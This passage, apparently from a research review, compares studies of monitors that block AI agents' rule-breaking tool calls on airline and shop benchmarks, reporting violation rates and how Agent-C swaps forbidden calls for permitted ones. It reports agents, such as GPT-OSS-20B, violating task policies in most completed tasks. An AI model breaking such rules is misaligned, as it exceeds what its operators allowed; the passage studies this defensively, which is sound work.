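The two studies' results can't be compared directly, because the studies used different definitions of a violation and different versions of the benchmark. Sah and colleagues also used small models and had a language model judge the actions, while He and colleagues used stronger models and had an ordinary program apply exact rules, some of which trace where a value came from. Even without safeguards, He and colleagues' agents broke no rules in 58% to 90% of the airline and shop tasks, whereas almost every task that GPT-OSS-20B completed in Sah and colleagues' study involved a violation.

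Together they suggest that blocking works better when the rules are exact and the agent can find a permitted alternative. Results for Agent-C, another system in Dantas and colleagues' review, support this. Agent-C replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one instead of only rejecting it. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

How much a verified plan adds is still unclear. He and colleagues added the components one at a time, with the monitor last, so they never tested the monitor with an unverified plan. Running that test with the same language models and rules would show whether verification helps agents recover or whether any reasonable plan works as well.
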